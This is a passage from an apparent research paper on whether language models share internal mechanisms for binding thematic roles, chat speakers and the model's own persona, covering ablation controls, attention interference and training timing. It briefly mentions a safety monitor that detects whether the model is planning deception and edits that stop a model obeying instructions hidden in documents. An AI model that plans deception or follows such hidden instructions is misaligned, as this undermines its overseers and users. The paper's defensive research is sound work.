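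The control task should also require the model to retrieve something, such as the last number in a message. Otherwise a head that fetches any earlier word would look like a head for roles. The tasks should be equally difficult, a condition that two of Dawlah and colleagues' six comparisons failed. The random control should also change the activations as much as the targeted ablation does, not just remove the same number of dimensions. In Qwen3.6-27B, their targeted ablation changed the activations about five times as much as the random one.

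Interference, which LISA predicts between any two kinds of role, would be another sign of sharing. But attention alone can produce it, because its weights have to add up to one. If the right word scores $s$ and each of $n$ other words scores $s - g$, the right word receives a weight of

$\dfrac{1}{1 + n e^{-g}}$

For a gap $g$ of 5, this is 0.94 with ten competitors and 0.60 with a hundred. For a gap of 10, it is still above 0.99 with a hundred. Facts about occupations would therefore interfere with thanking only if their keys matched the query fairly well. Interference would be evidence that the keys are similar, but not necessarily that they share a role code.

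Common timing in training would be weaker evidence, since many abilities improve together. It is also hard to measure. Aljaafari and colleagues report that the circuit for instruments became necessary by step 32 of 143,000, for locations by step 128, and for times by step 512, while the circuit for beneficiaries never met their criterion. Their estimates of when the circuits became concentrated are much less certain. For instruments, the estimate is step 50,000, which lies outside its own 95 percent confidence interval of 128 to 10,000.

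In most models, conversational roles in the strict sense can't develop at the same time as thematic ones, because developers usually introduce the chat template after the model has learned from ordinary text. A better question is whether chat training reuses the model's existing mechanism for thematic roles. If it does, directions learned from sentences about thanking before chat training should swap the speakers when applied to the chat-trained model.

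The mark on a model's own messages may arise even later. Qwen3.8-27B has it, but Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which share its architecture, do not. Li and colleagues conjecture that it forms when reinforcement learning rewards a model for keeping its own records apart from other text, and they suggest comparing versions before and after such training. Repeating the transfer test on those versions would show whether the new mark uses existing binding directions.

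### What each result would change

Full sharing would justify a single science of roles in the strong sense. Researchers could develop probes and edits on thematic roles, where it is easy to reverse who did what without changing the words, and then use them on conversations with little further fitting. This would help with a safety monitor that must tell whether the model or the user is planning a deception, since that requires both thematic and conversational roles. But sharing would also make edits riskier. If developers strengthened the mark of a message's source to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in a document, they would have to check that the model could still tell who did what to whom in that document.

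If the sharing is partial, as in the table, the traditional division into three kinds would be a poor guide to research. Thanking and occupations would belong together, and speakers would need their own probes and edits.

If retrieval were shared but the role codes were separate, researchers could map the retrieval heads once and use the map for every kind of role, but they would still have to fit probes and steering vectors separately for each kind. An edit meant to affect only speakers should target the code for speakers, because changing the heads could disturb all three kinds of role. If the shared heads also caused interference, benchmarks that test one kind of role at a time would overstate how well a model handles a long conversation about many people.

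If the three kinds of role share neither directions nor heads, failing to find binding for one kind would not be evidence about the others. The same methods could still be used to test each kind, including reversed texts, unrelated edits as controls and a check that the edits are strong enough.

These results would not automatically apply to the character the model plays. To test that character too, researchers could have the model write alternating lines for a judge and a nurse, learn the directions that swap the two voices, and add them to the table as a fourth kind. If directions learned from descriptions of judges and nurses did not affect the voices, research on described people would be a poor guide to the model's own persona.
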